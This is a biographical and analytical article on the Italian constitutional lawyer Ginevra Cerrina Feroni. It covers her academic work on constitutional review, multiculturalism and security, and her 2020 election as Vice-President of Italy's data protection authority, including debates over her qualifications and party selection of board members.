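# Ginevra Cerrina Feroni: from constitutional law professor in Florence to Vice-President of Italy's data protection authority

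## Legal education, academic career and public appointments

Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, an Italian constitutional lawyer, is full professor of Italian and comparative constitutional law at the University of Florence. She has also been Vice-President of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, since July 2020. When Parliament elected her to the Garante, she had held her chair for almost fifteen years and had already worked as an expert for three governments.

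The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, or Garante Privacy in its own publications, is an independent authority, a public body that regulates a field without taking instructions from the government. It dates from 1997, and Parliament elects the four members of its board for seven years. Its main tasks, according to Garante Privacy's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*, are to handle complaints, check that companies and public offices process personal data lawfully, restrict or ban processing where necessary, and advise Parliament and the government on laws that affect privacy. It also applies the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In 2025 the board adopted 807 decisions and the authority collected 37.7 million euros in fines, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Privacy*. A constitutional lawyer is a reasonable choice for the board, which reviews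 draft legislation as part of the authority's advisory work. The European Union's fundamental rights agency, FRA, also classes the Garante as a statutory human rights body in *Italian Data Protection Authority*. In July 2026, Cerrina Feroni took part in the meeting that adopted Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on a draft decree adapting Italian law to the EU's AI Act. She had studied independent authorities long before she joined one, and published an article on those in Spain in 2000.

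### Degrees and training

The fullest source on Cerrina Feroni's career before the Garante is a CV she signed in Florence on 12 June 2018. It is a self-certification, which in Italian law replaces official certificates and carries criminal penalties for false statements. This makes it more trustworthy than an ordinary CV, but it is still her own account, and there is little else to check it against for her degrees, teaching and university offices.

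She graduated in law at Florence with *110 e lode*, the top mark with honours. She lists the degree as one in constitutional law, presumably the subject of her thesis, since Italian law faculties award a general law degree. Her doctorate, from the University of Pisa, was in constitutional justice and the international protection of fundamental rights. Constitutional justice is the Italian term for the work of constitutional courts, including how statutes come before them, what kinds of ruling they can give and what Parliament has to do afterwards. The international part concerns rights under treaties, which in Europe means above all the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. She also completed the "Silvano Tosi" course in parliamentary studies and research, a postgraduate programme that both chambers of Parliament sponsor. By 2018 she had returned as a lecturer and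 joint head of its administrative law course.

She gives no dates for any of these qualifications. Her studies are also missing from two shorter biographies, IAPP's *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, and WomenTech's *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*, a speaker biography for an event on cybersecurity, personal data and AI. She must have graduated by about 1994, because she has been a lawyer since 1996 and candidates for the bar at that time needed a law degree followed by two years of practical training. The first article she lists, on the office of president of Italy's Constitutional Court, also came out in 1994. She may well have taken the Tosi course around 1995, when she published a commentary on the rules for election campaigns in the papers of the Association for Parliamentary Studies and Research, which has almost the same name as the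 course. The doctorate is harder to date. She contributed to a volume of essays by doctoral students in honour of the constitutional lawyer Alessandro Pizzorusso, but it appeared in 2005, when she had already qualified for a chair.

### The chair at Florence

Italian academics have traditionally risen from researcher (*ricercatore*) to associate professor (*professore associato*) and then to full professor (*professore ordinario*), the highest rank. Vittoria Barsotti, a comparative lawyer in Cerrina Feroni's department at Florence, was a researcher, then an associate professor from 1999 to 2005, and became a full professor in 2005 (Barsotti, 2020).

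In November 2003, Cerrina Feroni obtained the *idoneità*, a finding by a committee of professors that a candidate is fit for a chair. A university still had to appoint her, and she became a full professor, the top academic rank, at Florence on 1 November 2005. Her CV contains no explanation for the two-year interval.

The larger gap is before 2003. Cerrina Feroni names no earlier academic post, although a candidate for a chair would normally have held at least one of the lower ranks. After the two pieces of 1994 and 1995, she lists no publications until 2000. She may have spent those years on her doctorate and practising law, but this is a guess. She then published two articles on Spanish public law and, in 2002, a book on Germany's constitutional court. A monograph counts heavily towards a chair in Italian law faculties, so the book probably helped her gain the qualification a year later.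 The earliest teaching she dates is from 2004–05, between the qualification and the chair, when she taught comparative constitutional law to doctoral students at IMT Lucca, an institute for advanced studies, and public and administrative law to students of health-service management in the Faculty of Medicine.

Her CV lists her chair as Italian and comparative constitutional law, but her IAPP profile lists it as "European and Comparative Constitutional Law". The IAPP version may come from a mix-up with one of her courses at Florence, Comparative and European Constitutional Law.

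She has also remained a member of the Florence bar, on the special register for university professors. In 2018 she held her chair full-time, a status that limits private practice in Italy, so her title of *avvocato* does not show that she practised extensively.

### Teaching, associations and research

Her teaching at Florence spans the law school and the "Cesare Alfieri" school of political science. In 2018 she was responsible for two compulsory courses: Comparative and European Constitutional Law, for political science students, and a course on constitutional courts and the "multilevel" protection of fundamental rights, for law students and graduate students of international relations. "Multilevel" means that a person in Italy can invoke the same right under the national constitution, EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, before different courts that do not always agree. Data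 protection is one such right, though the course title does not indicate that she covered it.

Cerrina Feroni taught public law on contract to business and management undergraduates at Bocconi University in Milan. She lists five academic years there between 2006–07 and 2017–18, the last three consecutive. She also taught public law for two years from 2005 at the academy of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police force, under an agreement with the University of Florence. At Florence, she sat on the university's evaluation unit from December 2008 to February 2013 and was the rector's delegate for promoting the Italian language from 2008 to 2012.

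Cerrina Feroni has held office in two of the main associations of Italian public lawyers. Members of the Italian Association of Constitutionalists elected her to its national board in November 2015. She became a co-director of its journal and handled relations with sister associations abroad. She also served two terms as vice-president of the association for comparative public law, which WomenTech also reports, and sat on its board as an auditor in 2018. The Argentine association of constitutionalists made her an honorary member.

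Cerrina Feroni joined the board of the Cesifin foundation in 2006 and became vice-president in 2014, responsible for its public-law conferences and the book series that grew out of them. Cesifin, named after the jurist Alberto Predieri, studies financial institutions and has ties to the Florentine savings-bank foundation. Her role there probably accounts for some of her publications on banking and public finance, subjects that a specialist in constitutional courts might not otherwise have taken up.

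Cerrina Feroni led local teams in three rounds of PRIN, Italy's state programme for research projects of national interest. The 2005 project was on religious freedom in France, Germany and Italy; the 2007 project was on the family and multiculturalism; and the 2009 project was on waste management. She was also responsible for the Italian side of a joint study with German researchers on project finance, in which private investors pay for public works and recover the money from the income the works produce.

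By 2018 migration had become the main theme of her research. She directed a University of Florence project on integration in multicultural societies (2016–2018) and belonged to the Italian teams of SIRIUS and TRANSSOL, two projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. Sources differ on her role in a third Horizon 2020 project, RESPOND, on the governance of mass migration in Europe and beyond. Cerrina Feroni calls herself the project's coordinator. Her WomenTech speaker biography lists her as coordinator of "research units" within Horizon 2020 projects, meaning the teams of single universities or countries within a larger consortium. She probably led the Italian team rather than the whole project, because the WomenTech description is more recent and there is no reason to understate a speaker's role in such a biography.

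### Public appointments and newspaper columns

Three of her four main government appointments dealt at least partly with the division of powers between Italy's central state and its regions.

A ministerial decree of 29 July 2008 made Cerrina Feroni a legal adviser to the culture ministry, according to her CV, which is the only source for the appointment. She describes her brief as constitutional questions about cultural heritage and activities, including the ministry's relations with regional and local authorities and the administrative measures needed to put the answers into practice. Such questions are hard to avoid because the constitution reserves the protection of heritage to the state but lets the regions legislate on its promotion, and a museum or an archaeological site usually involves both.

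In June 2013 the government of Enrico Letta, a coalition of the centre-left and centre-right, set up a commission of experts on constitutional reform and appointed her to it, according to her CV and WomenTech. The commission could only propose changes, since amending the Italian constitution takes two votes in each chamber of Parliament and sometimes a referendum. Gaetano Quagliariello, then minister for constitutional reforms, edited a volume from the commission's work, *Per una democrazia migliore* ("For a better democracy"). She wrote in it about the two-chamber Parliament, the part of the constitution that deals with regions and local authorities, the form of government and the electoral system.

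In August 2019 the environment minister appointed her to the national technical commission on environmental impact, known as VIA-VAS. The commission carries out environmental impact assessments (VIA) of large projects such as pipelines, railways and power plants before the ministry decides whether they may go ahead. It also carries out strategic environmental assessments (VAS) of whole plans and programmes. Her earlier work on waste and renewable energy is relevant to this role. The event biography is the only source for the appointment, since her CV predates it by a year, and WomenTech gives no end date for her service.

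The same biography is also the only source for her most recent post. According to WomenTech, since 19 June 2023 she has belonged to a steering committee at the Prime Minister's office whose task is to determine the "essential levels of services", or LEP. These are the minimum standards for civil and social rights that the constitution requires throughout the country. The work is technical but has large political consequences, because guaranteed services cost money and limit how far regions can set their own policies. This is the only one of the four appointments that began after she joined the Garante, so from that date she was advising the government on one matter while sitting on an authority independent of it. The biography does not explain how the two roles fit together.

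Her smaller public tasks included examining candidates for jobs at the Senate and for admission to the bar in Florence. In October 2017 she gave evidence to the Senate's constitutional affairs committee on a bill to abolish the special pensions of former members of Parliament. According to the IAPP, she has often served on government and parliamentary committees.

Cerrina Feroni has also written for newspapers. She says she began a column in the *Corriere Fiorentino*, the Florentine edition of the national daily *Corriere della Sera*, in January 2016 and started writing for the *Corriere della Sera* in June 2018. WomenTech also lists columns in *Il Dubbio*, a daily with a strong interest in the courts, and the conservative *Il Giornale*, and contributions to the Rome daily *Il Messaggero*. It gives no dates for these, so it is unclear how many she wrote as a professor and how many as Vice-President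 of the Garante.

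## Scholarly fields, main publications and positions

Cerrina Feroni's first major book, *Giurisdizione costituzionale e legislatore nella Repubblica Federale Tedesca* (2002), is about a problem every constitutional court faces. If a court strikes down an unconstitutional statute at once, it may leave pensioners without a pension or the state without a tax, but it cannot write a replacement because making laws is Parliament's job. The German answer includes the types of ruling the court can give and the *Nachbesserungspflicht*, the legislature's duty to improve a law after passing it, both of which are named in the book's subtitle.

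### Constitutional review in Germany

Under the basic German rule, an unconstitutional statute is void from the start, and the law it replaced comes back into force. The Federal Constitutional Court often avoids this result. Rörig (2018) describes the alternatives in *Le pronunce di incostituzionalità e di incompatibilità costituzionale nella giurisprudenza costituzionale*, a study for the Italian Constitutional Court.

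The main one is a declaration of incompatibility, in which the Court finds the statute unconstitutional but leaves it on the books. Judges and officials must normally stop applying it and suspend pending cases until the legislature has acted. If a gap would be worse than the bad law, the Court can order them to keep applying it temporarily, usually until a fixed date. The Court first issued such a declaration in 1958, when civil servants' pay had fallen below the constitutional minimum. Without the pay law, there would have been no legal basis for paying them at all. The statute governing the Court did not mention such rulings until 1970.

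The Court can also hold that a law is "still" constitutional and warn the legislature to change it before it becomes unconstitutional. If a provision has several possible meanings, the Court can uphold it by requiring the interpretation that fits the constitution. It can also void part of a law and keep the rest.

The duty to correct a law follows from Article 20 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which binds the legislature to the constitutional order. According to German scholars, a legislature may also have to revisit a law if it relied on an estimate of the law's effects that proves wrong. Lawyers disagree about how far the Court's warnings bind the legislature.

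In June 1995, for example, the Court held that Germany's wealth tax had breached the principle of equality since at least 1983, because it counted real estate at outdated values and other assets at current ones. The Court did not void the tax, because the legislature could restore equality in several ways and was entitled to choose among them. Voiding it would also have upset public budgets and reopened tax years that were largely closed. The Court therefore let the old rules apply until 31 December 1996 and told the legislature to pass new ones by then. The legislature missed the deadline, so the tax lost its legal basis and the authorities stopped levying it.

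The main complaint about these rulings is that taxpayers still owed the unconstitutional tax for the earlier years. Critics say the rulings encourage careless drafting, since the legislature often has to correct the law only for the future. Rörig reports that the Court also seems stricter about laws that applied only briefly, although these did less damage.

Italian scholars had discussed this subject before Cerrina Feroni worked on it, at a 1988 seminar at Italy's Constitutional Court. It has remained topical. In *Tra tutela ordinamentale e discrezionalità legislativa*, a paper for a 2019 seminar, Fiano considers the German declarations as a possible model for Italy and concludes that the Italian rules need reform.

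### Integration in multicultural societies

In *Diritto costituzionale e società multiculturale* (2017), Cerrina Feroni takes a much more personal position and admits that the topic forces authors to reveal their own view of the world. The article grew out of a workshop at the Italian constitutionalists' annual conference in November 2015. She first published a shorter version as *Ragionando di strategie di integrazione multiculturale per l'Italia… senza retorica* (2016).

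Cerrina Feroni distinguishes the fact that groups with different values and customs live in the same country, which makes a society multicultural, from multiculturalism, a political and legal model that protects minority groups and promotes their identities. She objects to the model, which began in Canada and was officially adopted by the government there in 1971, and doubts that it suits Europe. Will Kymlicka, the Canadian philosopher best known for defending it, later accepted that it could not be exported everywhere, partly because Canada selects its immigrants and has secure borders. She argues that the British state dealt with immigrants through community leaders, exempted Sikhs from wearing motorcycle helmets and allowed Islamic councils to arbitrate family and inheritance disputes. In her view, such policies deepened divisions and led to segregation.

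Her central argument is that pluralism depends on equality. A state that respects every culture equally does so because all people have equal worth. In her view, pluralism would be meaningless without the dignity and freedom of the individual, so equality must take priority when the two cannot be reconciled. She adds that group rights can harm a group's weakest members, especially women, children and gay people, who may need the law's protection against their own community. She therefore rejects the "cultural defence", by which a defendant's background excuses a crime or reduces the penalty.

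In the article, Cerrina Feroni responds to Vittorio Angiolini's *Diritto costituzionale e società multiculturali* (2015), the paper that opened the workshop's debate. In her summary, Angiolini holds that rights belong to human beings by nature, whatever their culture, and that the state practises a fundamentalism of its own when it turns those rights into absolute values and imposes them on private life. He also thinks that the European Court of Human Rights has created an unacceptable hierarchy of religions through its rulings on religious symbols.

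They disagree most sharply over the full-face veil. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Strasbourg court upheld the French ban on covering the face in public, reasoning that it protected the conditions for "living together". Angiolini calls this a power of forced socialisation. Cerrina Feroni replies that showing one's face is "predialogical", meaning that people must be able to see each other before any exchange between cultures can begin. She considers the debate over the ordinary headscarf open, though she finds it "at least problematic" for teachers to wear one.

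This is the weakest part of her case. She treats the individual's free choice as a founding value, yet accepts that the woman in *S.A.S.* seems to have chosen the veil freely. She answers that social pressure makes such choices hard to assess, and mentions girls of five or six who wear headscarves in Berlin schools. But forcing someone to wear a veil is already a crime in Italy, punishable by up to four years in prison, and a general ban also affects women whom nobody has forced. She also makes the psychological argument that hidden faces signal danger in dreams and fairy tales, which is weak evidence for a criminal or administrative ban.

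She also wants Italians to break what she calls the taboo on their own identity. In her view, a democracy needs a people with a sense of belonging, and immigrants need a *Leitkultur*, or guiding culture, to refer to. The political scientist Bassam Tibi proposed this idea in Germany. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers a more modest alternative, constitutional patriotism, which lets people believe what they like as long as they accept the constitution's principles. Cerrina Feroni agrees with this principle but doubts that it can hold a community together. Yet she also takes the constitution as the starting point for an Italian guiding culture, and she is vague about what she would add to it, apart from a strong emphasis on Italy's classical and Christian heritage.

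Cerrina Feroni argues that Italy has demanded integration without paying for it. Under a 2009 law, foreigners applying for a residence permit sign an integration agreement in which they promise to learn Italian and the basics of the constitution, and the state promises to provide courses. The civics course lasts ten hours, which in most centres means two five-hour films. Italian language courses run for 160 to 200 hours, while the German courses run for 740. She puts Italian spending at 21 million euros, compared with more than 240 million a year in Germany. She prefers the German approach to the British and French ones. It combines respect for difference with active teaching of constitutional values.

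*Società multiculturali e percorsi di integrazione* (2017), which Cerrina Feroni edited with Veronica Federico, is broader. The two editors wrote the introduction, and other scholars wrote the studies of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy.

### Security as a "superprimary" value

In 2008 Cerrina Feroni and the administrative lawyer Giuseppe Morbidelli published an essay that called security a "superprimary" value. Italian constitutional lawyers call some interests, such as health, primary, so the prefix appears to rank security above them.

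The idea has a respectable history. Thomas Hobbes argued that people accept the state's authority so that it will protect their lives. The German constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee has argued that citizens have a fundamental right to security and that the liberal state has a matching duty to protect them. On this view, every other right depends on security, because people who fear for their lives cannot make much use of freedom of speech or movement.

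Caramaschi (2024), in *Dall'ordine pubblico alla sicurezza*, prefers to speak of a "security of rights" rather than a "right to security". If security is a separate right, a government can argue that it outweighs privacy or personal liberty, whereas a state whose task is to make existing rights secure must protect privacy as one of them. Italian public lawyers have disagreed about this since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Trombetta (2021), in *Diritto alla sicurezza o sicurezza dei diritti?*, an article on a proposal to write a right to security into the Italian Constitution.

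A German ruling of April 2013 shows how a court can take security seriously without ranking it first. The case concerned a central database of potential terrorists that combined information from the police and the intelligence services. Rörig reports that the Karlsruhe court upheld the basic structure of the database but found some of the rules excessive or too vague. It gave the legislature until the end of 2014 to correct those rules and let them apply in the meantime.

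Cerrina Feroni (2023), written when she was already at the Garante, returns to the subject of the 2008 essay. In *La parabola del principio di sicurezza*, she asks in the subtitle whether the principle has met its nemesis. She contrasts the "unacceptable" security of the response to Islamist terrorism with the "acceptable" security of the pandemic, when the state restricted rights to protect public health. She then discusses the courts' review of the state of emergency and treats the crisis of Parliament as an unintended consequence of the focus on security. Her position here is warier than the word "superprimary" suggests, since she considers the damage that security measures can do to a constitution.

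### Marriage and same-sex unions

In 2013, Cerrina Feroni published two short articles on same-sex marriage. One is a six-page reply to Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish constitutional lawyer who was justice minister when Spain opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2005. In the other, she and A. Bellizzi defend the "modern rationality" of distinguishing marriage from same-sex unions.

Rationality is the crucial word because equality allows the law to treat people differently only when there is a reasonable ground. Supporters of the distinction can point to a 2010 judgment in which Italy's Constitutional Court read the constitution's article on marriage as referring to a man and a woman. The Court also held that same-sex couples had a right to legal recognition and left the form to Parliament, which created civil unions in 2016. The distinction that Cerrina Feroni defended is therefore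 still part of Italian law.

Other courts have found less reason to distinguish between same-sex and opposite-sex couples. In February 2013 the German Constitutional Court held that a person in a registered same-sex partnership must be able to adopt their partner's adopted child. Austria's Constitutional Court went further in December 2017, striking down the rules that reserved marriage for opposite-sex couples and registered partnership for same-sex couples, with effect from the end of 2018. The case for a distinction is thus stronger as a reading of the Italian Constitution than as a general claim about what is rational.

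### Independent authorities and other fields

The article closest to her later work is "Le autorità amministrative indipendenti. Il caso spagnolo" (2000), a 21-page study of independent authorities in Spain. Such authorities pose a constitutional problem in a parliamentary system, where ministers run the administration and answer to Parliament for it. Independent authorities also exercise public power, for example by issuing rules or fines, but ministers do not run them and so cannot fairly be blamed for what they do. The usual defence is that some decisions need expertise and distance from party politics, especially when the government is one of the parties the authority must supervise. The usual safeguards are appointment by Parliament, fixed terms, reasoned decisions and review by the courts.

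Spain was a useful comparison for an Italian lawyer. Its constitution puts the government in charge of the administration, yet by 2000 the country had independent bodies for the stock market, nuclear safety and data protection. Italy had also created several such authorities in the 1990s, including the Garante, although its constitution did not mention them. At the Garante, Cerrina Feroni had to deal in practice with how such a body answers for its decisions.

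Much of her other work also uses foreign systems to examine Italian problems. She wrote commentaries for three editions of a legal code on the constitutional articles about administrative justice, the branch of the courts that hears disputes with public bodies. In 2004 she questioned whether the administrative judges' governing body was constitutional, and in 2018 she compared equivalent bodies across the European Union.

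Her work on banking covers the protection of savings, European bank supervision, Germany's public savings banks and the foundations that grew out of Italian savings banks. On health, she compared the mix of public and private care in Italy with that in Germany and Switzerland, and later studied the effect of immigration on the German health system. She edited a volume on waste in Italy, France and Germany and wrote on renewable energy. She also compared the management of museums in four European countries and the organisation and funding of Europe's opera houses.

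### The turn to data and AI

Her 2018 CV lists 124 publications, including edited books, introductions, case notes and short comments. Two entries are duplicates, since one of the 2013 articles on same-sex unions appears twice and an article on the president of the Constitutional Court appears under both 1994 and 2004. If each work is assigned to a single field based on its title, the remaining 122 divide roughly as follows.

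| Field | Works |
|---|---:|
| Parliament, government, parties, elections and regions | 35 |
| Banking, public finance, contracts and public property | 28 |
| Multicultural societies, migration and religion | 11 |
| Administrative justice | 9 |
| Environment, waste and energy | 9 |
| Health and welfare | 6 |
| Constitutional courts | 5 |
| Museums and opera houses | 5 |
| Family, marriage and intersex people | 4 |
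| Security | 2 |
| Other, including independent authorities | 8 |

None of the titles concerns data protection or AI. The closest are the article on Spain's authorities and a 2015 piece on discrimination and freedom of expression. Migration was her main research theme by 2018, but it accounts for far fewer works than political institutions or public finance.

Her main academic books on artificial intelligence and personal data date from her time at the Garante. With Carmelo Fontana and Edoardo Raffiotta, she edited *AI Anthology* (2022), a collection on the legal, economic and social aspects of artificial intelligence. She also edited *Commerciabilità dei dati personali* (2024), on whether and how people can trade their personal data. Her published scholarship therefore turned to these subjects after June 2018, and most probably after Parliament elected her in July 2020.

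## Election to the Garante board and appointment as Vice-President in July 2020

Parliament chose Cerrina Feroni under Article 153 of the Privacy Code, the 2003 statute that sets up the Garante and governs its board. Since a 2018 amendment, the article has required applicants to have experience in data protection itself, which made her a less obvious candidate than she would have been before.

### Article 153 and the limited vote

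*A.S. 1460*, a September 2019 briefing by the Italian Senate's research service, describes the rules that still applied in July 2020. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two of the board's four members. The members serve a non-renewable seven-year term and choose a President and a Vice-President from among themselves.

Anyone who wants a seat must apply. A notice must appear on the websites of both chambers and the Garante at least 60 days before the appointment, applications must arrive at least 30 days before it, and the applicants' CVs are published online. Applicants must offer guarantees of independence and have proven experience in data protection, particularly in law or computing.

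Once elected, members may not do any professional or consulting work, even unpaid, hold elected office, or work for another public or private body. Members who break these rules lose their seat. University professors go on unpaid leave, so Cerrina Feroni could join the board without giving up her professorship. The ban on consulting is open to interpretation when applied to expert committees of the state, such as the one on essential services that she joined in 2023.

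Both chambers use a limited vote, in which each voter names fewer candidates than there are seats, so with two seats each voter can name only one. A June 2012 result is consistent with this. The Chamber was filling two seats on the communications authority, for which the law prescribes the same kind of vote. The candidates of the two largest parties, which had reached an agreement, won with 163 and 148 votes, according to Blitz Quotidiano. If those parties' deputies could have written both names, each winner would have received about 300 votes.

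Suppose that all 630 deputies vote and each names one person. A candidate with 211 votes is then certain of a seat, because losing would require two rivals with at least 211 each, for a total of at least 633 votes. With 210 votes, the candidate could end up in a three-way tie. A majority that wants both seats has to split its votes between two candidates, and each must beat the opposition's candidate. If the opposition is united, this takes more than two-thirds of the Chamber, or over 420 deputies.

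In July 2020, the Italian government did not have enough deputies to win both of the Chamber's seats on the board. The centre-right opposition had about 250 deputies, and all the others together could have given two candidates only about 190 votes each. The opposition was therefore sure of one seat as long as it voted together.

In practice a candidate can win with fewer than 211 votes, because some deputies stay away or vote for outsiders. VareseNews' *Authority* (2012) reports that Giovanna Bianchi Clerici, backed by the League and the centre-right PdL, won a seat on the Garante that year with 179 votes.

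### From the Soro board to the votes of July 2020

The previous board took office on 19 June 2012 under Antonello Soro, a deputy of the centre-left Democratic Party (PD). Its term ended on 19 June 2019, before Parliament had elected a new board. Under a 2010 opinion of the Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions, the old board could stay in office for only 60 more days, until 17 August.

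On 7 August the government therefore issued a decree-law, an emergency measure that takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into law. The decree kept the board in office until 7 October at the latest, and only for routine or urgent business, according to an earlier version of the briefing by Senato della Repubblica. The Senate committee examining it then voted unanimously to move the deadline to 31 December.

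Vita's *Privacy, parla Antonello Soro. Sfide post Covid* noted that the board's term was in its fourth extension by the time Soro presented his last annual report in June 2020. MediaLaws' *One Year of Work of the Italian Data Protection Authority* attributes the delay to disagreement between the parties and then to the lockdown. The caretaker board continued to issue fines during this period. Panetta (2020), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*, lists fines of 11.5, 27.8 and 18 million euros imposed on three companies in the previous six months.

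On 2 July 2020, the leaders of the parliamentary groups scheduled the election in the Chamber for 4 p.m. on 14 July, together with the vote for two members of the communications authority. Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2020) specifies a vote by paper ballot. This time the vote went ahead, and the Chamber elected Cerrina Feroni and Guido Scorza, while the Senate elected Pasquale Stanzione and Agostino Ghiglia, according to IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members*.

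Stanzione, born in 1945, was a professor of private law who had graduated from Naples in 1968. Scorza was a lawyer who specialised in technology and the internet. Ghiglia was a politician and a former member of the right-wing National Alliance.

The four members met for the first time on 29 July and unanimously chose Stanzione as President and Cerrina Feroni as Vice-President, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente*. The IAPP had expected Stanzione to become President because of his seniority. There is no comparable explanation for Cerrina Feroni's appointment, but it meant that each chamber had elected one of the two top officeholders. The same was true of the Soro board in 2012, when the Chamber had elected the President and the Senate had elected the Vice-President, Augusta Iannini.

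### The Vice-President's powers

The Vice-President takes over the President's functions when he is absent or unable to act. The Privacy Code gives the office no other power, so the rest of the time Cerrina Feroni has one vote, like any other member.

The President represents the authority and chairs the board, and his vote prevails in a tie, which is possible with four members. Under the Garante's internal rules, he can also take urgent measures alone when there is no time to convene the board, which must then ratify them. The Vice-President can do these things only when standing in for him.

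As Vice-President, Cerrina Feroni ranks above Scorza and Ghiglia but has no greater say in the board's decisions. She also receives the same pay as they do, two-thirds of the President's. The President is paid as much as the first president of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court.

### Experience in data protection

Cerrina Feroni's 2018 CV lists no publication whose title is about data protection, so it is fair to ask whether she met the requirement of proven experience in the field.

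Cerrina Feroni would have easily met the requirements of the old Article 153, which called for recognised experts in law or computing and required both disciplines on the board. Blitz Quotidiano quoted this wording in 2012 to mock the choice of a dermatologist, but it considered another of the four new members, a constitutional lawyer, to be qualified. The 2018 reform, which adapted Italian law to the GDPR, required experience in data protection instead.

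On a strict reading, she did not meet the requirement for proven experience in data protection. If a distinguished career in another branch of law were enough, the new wording would have changed very little. The mention of law and computing indicates what kind of data protection experience counts, but such experience is still required. "Proven" also suggests that applicants must be able to show evidence of it. None of her main government appointments up to then was closely related to the Garante's work.

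Her defenders can reply that the law requires experience, not publications, and that her CV ends two years before the election. The GDPR is less strict, requiring the qualifications, experience and skills that members need for their duties, "in particular" in data protection. Many of those duties suit a constitutional lawyer, since the board reviews draft laws and has to weigh privacy against press freedom, public health and security. Her teaching on fundamental rights and her article on Spain's independent authorities are also relevant.

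These are good reasons to want a constitutional lawyer on the board, but they do not fully answer the objection, because the article requires experience in a particular field, not just skills the Garante could use. On the wording alone, the strict reading is more convincing, and little in her known record before July 2020 satisfies it. However, the Senate briefing describes a procedure with no independent check on applicants. Deputies and senators judge the requirement themselves and vote by ballot, without recording their reasons.

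Published critics have concentrated on the mix of professions on the board, and none appears to have challenged her qualifications by name. MediaLaws described the four members as two law professors, a lawyer and a politician. In August 2020, Panetta, a lawyer who had once worked at the Garante, wanted the authority to draw on computer scientists, economists, philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists as well.

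*Sull'indipendenza del Garante Privacy* (2026), a policy paper by the Italian digital rights group Progetto Winston Smith, argues that a board dominated by lawyers pays attention to formal legality and misses technical and economic problems. Such a board may order companies to do things that their systems cannot easily do, that small firms cannot afford, or that do not change the incentives behind the problem. The group wants engineers, economists and communication specialists on the board, and states that its criticism does not concern individual members.

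This objection is stronger than the one about publications. Even a law professor who had published many articles on the GDPR would not have told the board how a recommendation system works. The 2018 reform also made a board without technical specialists easier to defend, because the new text no longer requires expertise in both law and computing. The old requirement had achieved little, though, since none of the four members elected in 2012 was a computing specialist.

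### Party selection and independence

Parties were already dividing the seats before 2020. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the PD put forward Soro and Licia Califano in 2012, and the PdL put forward Iannini and Bianchi Clerici. Blitz Quotidiano compared this to the "Cencelli manual", Italian shorthand for sharing out public offices according to each party's strength. Two smaller parties, Italia dei Valori and the Radicals, refused to take part in the Chamber's vote because they considered the agreement a carve-up.

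The board elected in 2020 faced similar criticism in November 2025. The Garante had fined the public broadcaster RAI 150,000 euros because its investigative programme *Report* had aired a conversation between the former minister Gennaro Sangiuliano and his wife. *Report* then revealed that Ghiglia had visited the headquarters of Brothers of Italy, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, the day before the fine.

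QdNapoli (2025) quotes the PD leader, Elly Schlein, on the board's conflicts of interest and its "strong permeability" to politics. She and Giuseppe Conte, leader of the Five Star Movement, wanted all four members to resign, including Cerrina Feroni. Neither singled her out in the remarks that the newspapers reported.

Meloni answered that the government had no power to dismiss the board. She added that Parliament had elected it under a government of the PD and the Five Star Movement, that its President was the PD's choice, and that the two parties could perhaps have chosen better. Gagliardi's Il Sole 24 Ore article *Report case, Schlein and Conte* also quotes Sigfrido Ranucci, the presenter of *Report*, who pointed out in reply that the board had one member from the League and one from Brothers of Italy.

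Meloni was right about the date and who was in government, but the limited vote had also given seats to the opposition, which then included her party. Gagliardi's article connects Stanzione with the PD, Scorza with the Five Star Movement and Ghiglia with Brothers of Italy, but names no party for Cerrina Feroni. By elimination, Ranucci's count would make her the League's choice, but he was in open conflict with the board, and such a remark is weak evidence. Members of Parliament vote on these appointments in secret, so the official record cannot show who nominated her.

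Critics of party selection can cite the exchange between Schlein and Conte, who wanted a board free of politics, and Meloni, who replied by pointing out which party had chosen whom. If politicians regard a seat as theirs, people whom the Garante fines will suspect that a member decided the case out of loyalty, even when this is untrue. The limited vote encourages parties to regard seats this way because it works best for those that agree on a single name in advance.

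One argument for the appointment system is that the GDPR expressly allows parliaments to appoint the members of data protection authorities. Members serve for seven years, which is longer than a parliamentary term, and cannot be reappointed, so they have no second term to seek. The limited vote also prevents an ordinary majority from taking all the seats, as it could if deputies could write two names. Ghiglia argued that because the board was independent, its members had no reason to resign when politicians told them to.

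Progetto Winston Smith takes a middle position. It reads three judgments by the EU's Court of Justice, against Germany in 2010, Austria in 2012 and Hungary in 2014, as showing that the method of appointment matters less than whether members, once appointed, are protected from instructions and have a secure term. In the Hungarian case, the Court objected to the government ending a supervisor's term early as part of a reorganisation. An Italian law to remove the 2020 board could well have met the same objection, even if the complaints about the board's independence were sincere. The members were free to resign, as Scorza did in January 2026.

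The group does criticize the Garante for having no public criteria for deciding which cases to open first, and for publishing decisions that do not show how each member voted. Without a record of individual votes, outsiders cannot confirm or rule out the suspicion that Cerrina Feroni sided with any party's interests in a given case.

Members elected by party agreement can therefore still be legally independent. It is harder to establish whether they are independent in practice, and publishing their individual votes would probably help more than changing who elects them.

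At the end of 2019, shortly before her election, a draft amendment to the budget bill, Senate bill 1586, proposed adding a fifth member to the Garante as president. *Emendamento al disegno di legge di bilancio* gives the aim as strengthening the authority's independence and impartiality. The prime minister would have proposed the president after a cabinet decision, and the head of state would have made the appointment. The relevant parliamentary committees would have had to approve the candidate by a two-thirds majority of their members. Parliament would still have elected the other four members by limited vote.

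The two-thirds rule would have forced the government to choose a candidate acceptable to at least part of the opposition, and a fifth member would have made ties less likely. But the government would also have chosen the head of an authority that supervises government ministries, and the board would have lost the right to elect its President. Parliament did not adopt the change, so in July 2020 it again elected four members.

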